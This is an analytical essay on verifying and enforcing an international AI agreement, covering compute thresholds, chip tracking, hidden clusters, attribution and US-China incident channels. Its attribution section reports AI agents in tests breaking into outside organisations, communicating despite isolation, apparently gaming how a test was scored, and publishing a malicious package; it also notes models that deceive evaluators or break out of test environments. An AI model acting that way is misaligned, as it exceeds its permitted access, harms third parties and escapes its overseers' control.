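A treaty can make mild responses easier by specifying when they follow. Its members might agree, for example, that any unexplained anomaly leads to a written question, that an anomaly still unexplained after 60 days leads to a visit, and that three such anomalies in a year lead to a report to all members. A government could then question its neighbour as a matter of procedure rather than as a deliberate insult. The automatic steps should stop before punishment, because some anomalies will be false alarms. Members should also test the running total of anomalies as well as each one individually.

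Responding to small violations without leaving the treaty requires a continuous record of anomalies. Montzka's team could show that CFC-11 emissions had changed in 2012 only because years of consistent earlier measurements gave them a baseline. A shared record would also make it harder for a government to ignore an ally's lapses and document only a rival's.

An impartial fact-finder can establish what happened before governments decide how to respond. In the CFC-11 case, scientists from several countries published their methods and data, so Chinese experts could check the accusation, whereas outsiders cannot check the American claim about Lop Nur in the same way. But a fact-finder also needs a mandate that the accused state's allies cannot end, as Russia did with the UN team investigating chemical attacks in Syria.

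The best evidence for gradually increasing penalties comes from villages. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that shared pastures, forests or irrigation water. Where these arrangements had lasted for generations, penalties usually depended on how serious and frequent the offences were, and the first penalty was often very small. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand a little cash and some sake. These villages reserved ostracism and banishment for the worst offenders.

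Ostrom argued that people keep rules for sharing a resource as long as they believe that most others do. When an offender pays a small fine, both the offender and the neighbours learn that cheating is noticed. If a normally honest farmer takes extra water in a desperate season, a heavy fine might turn him against the whole system. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, including graduated sanctions, and found them well supported overall. But the communities differed in many other ways, so such studies cannot isolate the effect of graduated sanctions.

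Villagers meet every day and usually find it hard to leave their village, while a powerful state can abandon a treaty and refuse to pay any fine. Treaty members could therefore copy the mildest village penalties more easily than the harshest. For example, a treaty's secretariat could send a written question after every recorded anomaly, whichever state it concerned.

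## What small violations of an AI agreement could be detected and attributed?

AI has no treaty secretariat to send such a question. As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement in force that limits AI development and provides for verification. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit how much computing anyone may use to build a system.

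In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promise a channel for AI incidents. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Either side could easily break such a promise deniably, because there is no agreed text to quote.

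The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and that this self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Every scheme for verifying an international limit on AI development is still a proposal. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

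### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, during which computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights. The largest runs use thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, for months. Developers keep them in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Chips and data centres are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which fit on a small storage device.

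Many proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which an agreement's rules apply. The usual unit is the FLOP, an arithmetic operation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The strictest would start monitoring at 10²².

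Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, these thresholds correspond to the following numbers of chips:

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10²² | About 10 |
| 10²⁴ | About 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | About 10,000 |
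| 10²⁷ | About 1 million |

A developer with a tenth as many chips could finish the same run in ten months. Looking for large data centres is therefore not enough to enforce a limit on total operations.

AI has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that no specific quantity of computing is known to be especially significant, and that small differences in computing usually produce small differences in a model's performance. Judged by its effect, a run 5% over a threshold would therefore normally be a small violation. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same number of operations, so an excess that is harmless when the parties sign may matter a few years later.

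### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. One uses security features built into AI chips to keep signed records of what each chip computed. Two more use separate devices, one using network taps that copy some of the data passing between chips and the other using sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

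They designed these layers for "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They warn that methods based on random samples and approximate measurements may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. They think only the chip features and the network taps might reveal small-scale use of a powerful model. Sensors are too imprecise, and a small violation involves fewer people who might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, but a few trusted engineers might be enough to misuse a small cluster.

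*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the approaches as complementary and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Inspectors and whistleblowers would most naturally count as oversight, cryptographic evidence about a computation as proof, and monitored chips or data centres as infrastructure.

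### Five kinds of small breach

An AI agreement could leave room for doubt about quite different things, and the access needed to resolve the doubt would differ too.

| Possible breach | What is in doubt | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| A training run slightly over the threshold | The amount of computation | Training records and a trusted computer to test them on |
| Several runs that should count as one | The meaning of the rule | The history of each model |
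| A small undeclared cluster of chips | Whether it exists | Satellite images for large sites; power records, purchase records or informants for small ones |
| Missing chips | What happened to them | Inspections, or chips that report their location |
| Permitted computing put to a forbidden use | The purpose | Detailed records of what the chips did |

### Counting the operations

If a developer truthfully declares a model's design and training data, a verifier can calculate how many operations the training took. Confirming the declaration is harder. The verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results roughly match the developer's records, but this needs a computer that the verifier trusts to give correct results and the developer trusts not to leak its secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,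 call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Without this check, outsiders could not tell a training run at the compute threshold from one 5% above it.

Violations split across several training runs are harder to judge, because the two sides may agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the runs should count as one. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, then improves it in a second run of the same size. Each run is legal by itself, but together they exceed the limit by 60%. A developer might also use one model to write training material for another. Baker and colleagues note that generating this material may be a growing part of training, although strictly it involves running a finished model rather than training one.

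Some proposals try to close this gap. One of the four with thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten found sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. Another would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. Chips with suitable security features could also sign certificates showing which code, data and earlier models produced a new one. A verifier could then trace a model's ancestry, but the treaty would still have to specify which ancestors count. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with the SS-19 missile, because they had never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", even though they could agree on the SS-19's size.

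### Looking for hidden clusters

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In a test, one method for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The evidence comes from this single study, and four missed sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may do better.

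The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s may need a row of cooling towers beside a fairly small building, which is unusual. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. Electricity records are also weak evidence of a small cluster, because many ordinary businesses use as much power.

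These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not confidently rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal. By the calculation above, even 10,000 could reach 10²⁵ operations in a month, so a government could seriously violate that threshold with a cluster that satellites might miss. The strictest proposal would require monitoring groups of just 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to find.

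Monitoring very small clusters would also involve ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. To verify a limit in the tens of H100s, inspectors would have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming computers.

### Missing chips

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. Software advances may let sites that each have perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together, so no single site would need to be conspicuous. Chips are easier to follow from the start because very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need.

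If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But that search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further research. These gaps in public information are not evidence that anyone has hidden a million chips.

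Once the parties had agreed on an inventory, missing chips would be easier to detect than missing plutonium powder, because chips can be counted. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start at once if governments let them into data centres to count chips and install cameras. Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a large site were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. They would then have to rule out that a missing chip had broken down, or that the owner had scrapped it or moved it for repair.

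Chips could also report their own approximate location. A chip would answer messages from servers at known places, and because signals take time to travel, a quick answer would show that it was nearby. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, but if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in its place. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, mainly methods that could be in place within about a year. They suggest these methods could later help monitor international agreements. But a method that can catch a smuggler may fail against a government with its own chip laboratories. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the violator is a well-resourced state, think chips will probably need better protection against tampering first.

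### Permitted chips, forbidden purposes

A declared data centre can also do forbidden work. One way to check for this is compute accounting, which resembles the plutonium ledger. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did in total, subtracts the declared work, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

A small percentage error in estimating a large data centre's total computing can hide an entire training run. At the rate assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the verifier's estimate were wrong by 1%, it could miss 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run above a 10²⁵ threshold. The plutonium accounts at Rokkasho had the same weakness. The problem gets worse as data centres grow, and would also get worse if governments lowered the threshold.

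A developer could also break the agreement by misusing a little computing at declared sites and a little more at an undeclared one, with neither amount large enough to be a violation alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as designing each check to detect violations half as large as the one the parties want to prevent.

Even an accurate total doesn't show what the chips were used for. Patterns in power use may help distinguish training a model from running one, but they are too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training was allowed. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a government that is trying to mislead the verifier. They consider it more promising to limit how much data can move in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. This would prevent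 some violations rather than detect them, and inspectors would still need access to check that the limits stayed in place.

To check more detailed rules, the verifier would need information that developers and governments want to keep secret. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that could help. A developer runs an agreed program on its private data, and the verifier can confirm that it used the right program and data while seeing only the result. If the result is just "pass" or "fail", the verifier learns very little else.

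### What anyone has tested

The simplest detection methods have been used the longest. Nuclear inspectors have relied on cameras and random checks for decades, and intelligence agencies already watch foreign governments. Nobody has yet used inspections to enforce an international limit on AI, but governments know how to organise them.

The digital methods are much less mature. Baker and colleagues cite a limited, openly published version of the certificates that record how a model was produced, and an experiment demonstrating a way to check training records. The UK's AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have also piloted confidential safety tests on protected hardware. These demonstrations are useful, but a pilot among willing partners doesn't show that the technology would withstand a hostile state.

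The record of hardware security gives reason to doubt it. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. Many flaws built into a chip can't be fixed later, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

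Separate sensors and network taps would avoid some of these problems, but much of the equipment and analysis still needs development. Precise accounting might require millions of devices, one for every chip. Fitting one to each server rack instead could save money, but the larger margin of error would hide more small violations.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, also think verification is achievable, though most of the technology needs more work. The three reports are not independent, because Scher and one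 of Baker's co-authors also contributed to the Oxford report. None of the reports shows that states could reliably catch small violations.

### Who broke the rule?

When a violation originates in a country, its government can blame a company, a foreign customer who rented the chips over the internet, or the AI system itself. Any of these explanations might be true. They work best as a defence when the violation is small, since one that used 100,000 chips for several months would be hard for a government to overlook.

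Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to assign blame. A cloud provider, which rents out computing, should usually notice a customer's violation before an international verifier does, and a government should usually notice a company's violation before the verifier too. If the provider or government reports the violation, suspicion falls on whoever it reported, and if it doesn't, suspicion falls on it as well.

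But a government that had ordered a violation could appear innocent by reporting the company that carried it out. An honest provider could also fail to notice a violation, particularly if it was small or customers' data were encrypted. Silence would be better evidence of complicity if inspectors could show that the provider had ignored a warning.

The claim that an AI system acted without permission is more plausible than it once was. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.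 METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier. Under a strict version of the reporting rule, OpenAI's failure to report the attack for a week might have looked like complicity. A treaty would need to set the reporting deadline from the date when a company could reasonably have known about a breach, and that date could itself be disputed.

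Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models entered the systems of outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents show that the excuse can be true, but not that it would be true in another case. The agents broke into computers, which is different from starting a forbidden training run. People had chosen to run the tests in both incidents, so the agents' independence matters more to intent than to responsibility. The same was true of the South Korean government's claim that it had not authorised its scientists' experiments.

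An investigator would want records of what instructions the agents had received, what access they had, and how quickly anyone tried to stop them once the breach was known. The developer holds most of these records. Without access to them, a foreign government could not distinguish an agent that exceeded its instructions from one that followed them. The records would need protection against later editing, and the parties would have to agree before any incident on how long to keep them.

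### Smuggled chips and copied models

The United States already accuses Chinese companies of getting around its controls on AI technology. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a China-linked network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models, then training on those answers to copy the models' abilities. American officials have made similar charges, and China denies them.

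The smuggling charges concern American export law, and the copying charges mainly concern a company's terms of use and intellectual property. Neither involves a breach of an arms-control treaty, and China never agreed to these rules as limits on its own AI development. Proof of the charges would therefore be weak evidence of whether China would keep a treaty it had chosen to sign.

The disputes do show what attribution would involve. Smuggled chips can pass through several private firms, so finding one in a Chinese data centre would not show who had ordered it or whether the government knew. The chip might also be legal, since Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China under licence, including the H200, according to VOA. An inspector would therefore need the chip's serial number and sales records. The alleged copying is difficult to detect because each account may look like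 an ordinary customer's, and the pattern appears only when someone examines thousands of accounts together.

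## How could an AI agreement answer small violations?

The treaty record mostly supports patience with a small violation. A government can log it, ask about it in private and stay in the agreement. This approach assumes that one small breach cannot be decisive and that the injured side will have time to react if more follow. Both assumptions were reasonable for missiles. A missile hidden in 1987 was no more powerful six years later, and it was probably less reliable because its owner could not test it. Hidden chips are different because better algorithms let them do more each year.

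### A hidden cluster

Suppose an agreement allows each party a fixed amount of AI computing, and one party secretly keeps a cluster of chips with 1% as much. Meanwhile, algorithms improve, so the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of g every year. If the hidden cluster has a share s of the allowance, it can do what the full allowance could do at the start after t years:

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

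With s = 0.01, this takes about 4.2 years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and 2.6 years if they improve 6-fold.

The 3-fold rate comes from a paper by researchers at the research group Epoch AI and their colleagues. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 14 to 5 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A 6-fold rate is just above that range, although later work by Epoch also pointed to faster progress.

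| Hidden share of the allowance | Years at 1.8-fold a year | Years at 3-fold | Years at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Washington's disputes with Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile each lasted about six years, longer than six of the nine durations in the table.

The calculation assumes that the violator obtains the new algorithms, that they help a small cluster as much as a large one, and that the hidden chips keep working. If 10% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 4.2 years would become 4.6. Some improvements probably help large training runs most, which would delay the violator further. An agreement might also slow the research itself, but limits on chips alone would not be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the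 development of superintelligence, cites early research which found that developers had produced about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

The hidden cluster also doesn't catch up with anyone who is still allowed to advance. Honest parties can use the better algorithms too, so the cluster always has 1% of their computing and adds little in a race for the lead. It matters much more if a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, or if the agreement has stopped everyone else from advancing.

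A single training run that goes 10% over its limit is far less worrying than a secret stock of chips. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the extra computing is worth about one month of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a patient response is easier to defend.

### Forgiveness in a race

Generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive up to a third of defections in the standard game, but only because the injured player can still retaliate later. If each defection has a 10% chance of putting the violator beyond retaliation, the share that can safely be forgiven falls to about 26%, and if the chance is one in three, it falls to zero.

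A large prize makes forgiveness even riskier. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 100 points and that each defection has a 1% chance of winning it. Defecting then gains 3 points on average instead of 2, while certain retaliation in the next round takes away slightly less than 3. Even a player who never forgave would need a longer punishment to deter cheating, and longer punishments do more harm after a false alarm.

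Governments that strongly believed a small lead in AI would become permanent might never sign an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a country expecting to keep its lead permanently has no reason to give rivals early warning of its progress. States that do sign probably think rivals can overtake a small lead, which makes it safe to forgive some small violations, but they may change their minds as AI improves.

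The numbers are also about forgoing punishment. A government can be slow to punish and still investigate within days, and the hidden-cluster calculation is mainly a reason to investigate quickly.

### Breaches defined in advance

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement meant more to limit surprise than to limit development. The United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if the two didn't match. The parties would decide beforehand which breaches were significant and what would follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley also wants monitoring during training and a fast way to challenge suspicious activity. If the secretariat discovered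 a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model, it would be too late for a warning.

Agreeing on the definition in advance limits double standards, but it also shows a violator how far it can go. Sidney Graybeal had the same worry about exact limits in the 1970s. Counting repeated small breaches together would reduce this problem.

Keeping the definition up to date as algorithms improve is harder. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run, so Daley does not regard training compute as a permanent measure. He proposes short cycles of joint testing and revision. But the scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system took two decades, and every revision of an AI agreement would give each government another chance to block it.

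Daley also warns that demands for certainty can defeat an agreement. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

He expects a similar problem with AI, made worse by fear of spying. A state that fears inspectors will learn its secrets restricts their access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home then cite the doubt and demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can add to that fear, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a data centre's records can also work out a laboratory's development schedule.

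As a partial remedy, Daley suggests that jointly trusted experts test possible ways to cheat under agreed assumptions and publish how uncertain their results are. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was near, but it would not persuade someone who opposed the agreement for other reasons. Daley accepts that some objections will expose real defects, but supporters could still misuse his warning to dismiss a real gap, such as a hidden cluster, as a pretext.

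### Inspections without an accuser

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from Uppsala University in Sweden by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new international body that would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports and cloud computing use. An unusual pattern of computing could then trigger an inspection automatically, without one government having to accuse another. The paper draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties.

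No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. One argument is that states do not request them when a great power protects the suspected violator, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because no member has requested an inspection of an unprotected state either. Automatic inspections would also help with the other reasons for hesitation, since no government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk looking foolish by requesting one.

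Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. Suppose the body tests data from 500 data centres every week. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would send inspectors to innocent sites about 260 times a year. The IAEA already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so a large inspectorate could probably handle that many. At 5%, it would make 1,300 such visits, and each would expose some commercial or military secrets.

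Recruiting inspectors would be difficult too. According to the proposal, inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to revise their methods constantly, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

A powerful state could still turn inspectors away. With an automatic trigger, no government has to make an accusation to start an inspection, but other governments would still have to respond to the refusal. They would at least have a clearer case, because a state can explain away an odd power reading more easily than its refusal of an inspection that every member has promised to allow.

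### Threatening the data centres

MIRI's draft agreement is much stricter. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations and hand over all the code, and inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods. The agreement would also restrict research, although MIRI has not settled on how to define what it would ban. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure. MIRI expects leaders to support this if they come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

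Even this regime would miss some chips. A member of the MIRI team guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. He is optimistic that this would be too few for a serious project, and expects the number to fall as chips break. But 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, a thousand times the reporting threshold. He discusses letting international authorities run a supervised project with as many chips as a violator might have hidden, to find out what the violator could achieve. He is undecided because the project could develop the technology that the agreement was meant to stop.

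The willingness to destroy data centres is most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous. If a leader thought that stopping a real superintelligence project would do nine times as much good as a mistaken attack would do harm, the earlier rule for accusations would justify attacking at 10% confidence. In the example of 1,000 inspections, 15% of single alarms were correct. A leader who applied the rule mechanically would therefore attack after one alarm, and 85% of those attacks would hit innocent targets.

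MIRI's defenders can reply that the agreement allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that less drastic checks would come first. That works if there is time for them. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war, and would therefore require far more confidence that a violation had occurred. A threat to attack over a few missing chips would hardly be credible, so MIRI's agreement would depend on its milder measures for most small violations.

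In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals could begin by secretly degrading a training run through cyberattacks or insiders, and eventually bomb the data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

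Secret sabotage lets a state choose how much damage to do in response to a small violation, without accusing anyone, but it is also deniable. The victim may think that its software failed and not learn that cheating has consequences. It may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Under an agreement, secret sabotage would be hard to defend as a lawful countermeasure, since the injured state must normally ask the violator to comply and give notice first.

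Supporters of sabotage can answer that a ruined training run delays a project even if the victim learns nothing from it. This argument is reasonable for a large project that intelligence agencies have already found. It is weaker for a small hidden cluster, because a rival cannot disrupt a project it does not know about.

### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, doubts that any agreement with China could work. In September 2026 he said Beijing had already refused to slow its most advanced AI development and nobody could check whether it kept its promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

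Sacks is right that any count of chips would start with large gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). But smuggling is better evidence against relying on export controls alone than against an agreement that lets inspectors into China.

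Sacks also contrasts AI with the Cold War, when he thinks verification was possible. But verification was incomplete then too, as Paul Nitze conceded when he defended the INF Treaty. A sceptic could reply that Nitze's defence relied on a small hidden force being nearly harmless, which may not be true of a hidden AI cluster whose abilities grow every year. This objection is serious for an agreement that halts AI development, but weaker for one like Daley's, under which the honest parties keep advancing too.

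China has its own doubts about American promises. An account linked to Chinese state media, quoted by the Associated Press, demanded that Washington first show that its safety rules bind American companies. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the two leaders don't yet need a formal agreement and could start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Such an acknowledgment would be easy to agree on because there would be nothing to verify, but it wouldn't restrain anyone.

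### A channel for accidents

The United States and China have begun by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents, a more modest step than agreeing on limits. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi agreed to the channel days later.

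Such a channel could help separate accidents from cheating. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early, and that the two sides could do this without first trusting each other.

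A prompt report is useful evidence even if the other side cannot check every detail. Suppose a training run has exceeded its limit and the other government thinks an accident and cheating are equally likely. If 70% of honest developers would report the mistake before anyone asked, and 20% of cheats would do so as cover, a report raises the chance that it was an accident to 78%. Silence lowers it to 27%. But if the agreement forgave every reported overrun, more cheats would report theirs. If 60% did, a report would raise the chance only to 54%. The parties should therefore treat a report as a reason for leniency, but still check it.

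The channel also depends on companies, which will often know about an incident before their governments do, but Lim and Kok note that it has no role for the private sector. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest government might send its warning late. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two governments would use the channel effectively. Earlier lines of communication have failed in other ways, as in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

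The two countries seem to share some concerns. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that incident notification and uncontrollable agents were among the most practical places to start. China's voluntary safety framework already lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Negotiators could make each of these behaviors a category of reportable incident.

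By mid-November, however, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Neither government appears to have published the dialogue's results by early December.

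The unwritten understanding on military AI is also unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then referring to "major" military operations. A single drone strike launched by an AI system without human approval would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

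China and the United States hold their AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This brings the dialogue to the attention of senior officials, but a dispute over chip exports could interrupt it when the two sides need to discuss an incident. A separate standing body, like the consultative commissions in nuclear treaties, would be less exposed to trade disputes.

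### One overrun under two regimes

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. A company declares a run of exactly that size, but inspectors estimate it used 10% more. Their standard error is 8% of the limit, so a run exactly at the limit would produce an estimate at least this high about 11% of the time. The company says a hardware fault forced it to repeat part of the training. It argues that the repeated work shouldn't count toward the limit, and the agreement has no rule on this.

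A lenient regime records the estimate and gives the company 60 days to explain. This works well if the company is honest, because it shows the inspectors its fault logs and the parties clarify the rule without anyone making an accusation. Even if the excess was real, the company gained only about a month of algorithmic progress.

If the company is cheating, it may finish training and copy the model before the 60 days are over. It can then train the model further in a second run, go 10% over again and blame another fault. A regime that judges each run separately may never act. Adding the runs together will work better, because after four such runs the total excess would be 2.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if each run takes six months, this will take the inspectors two years, and at the 3-fold rate the same chips could by then do nine times as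 much. An innocent company's four runs will also look suspicious if the inspectors' method always reads 10% too high.

The lenient regime could keep the model under joint seal until the inspectors finish their inquiry. This would stop a cheating company from using the model in the meantime, but an honest company would have to delay its product after every false alarm.

A strict regime stops the run within three days and imposes sanctions unless the company can prove its innocence. This would interrupt a real violator at the first step, but an honest company that kept its runs 5% below the limit would still get an estimate above it about 27% of the time. With 20 such runs a year, the regime would punish about five innocent developers. Companies could reduce the risk to 1% per run by staying 19% below the limit, but then the limit in practice would be much lower than the one their governments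 had signed.

The company's government may see the stoppage as an attempt to slow its AI industry, particularly since the rule on repeated work was unclear. It may then restrict inspectors' access, which would make the next estimate less accurate and another false alarm more likely. Other companies would learn to hide their mistakes instead of reporting them through the incident channel. A government planning a serious violation could avoid declared data centres and use a hidden cluster, which the strict limit on declared runs would not help inspectors find.
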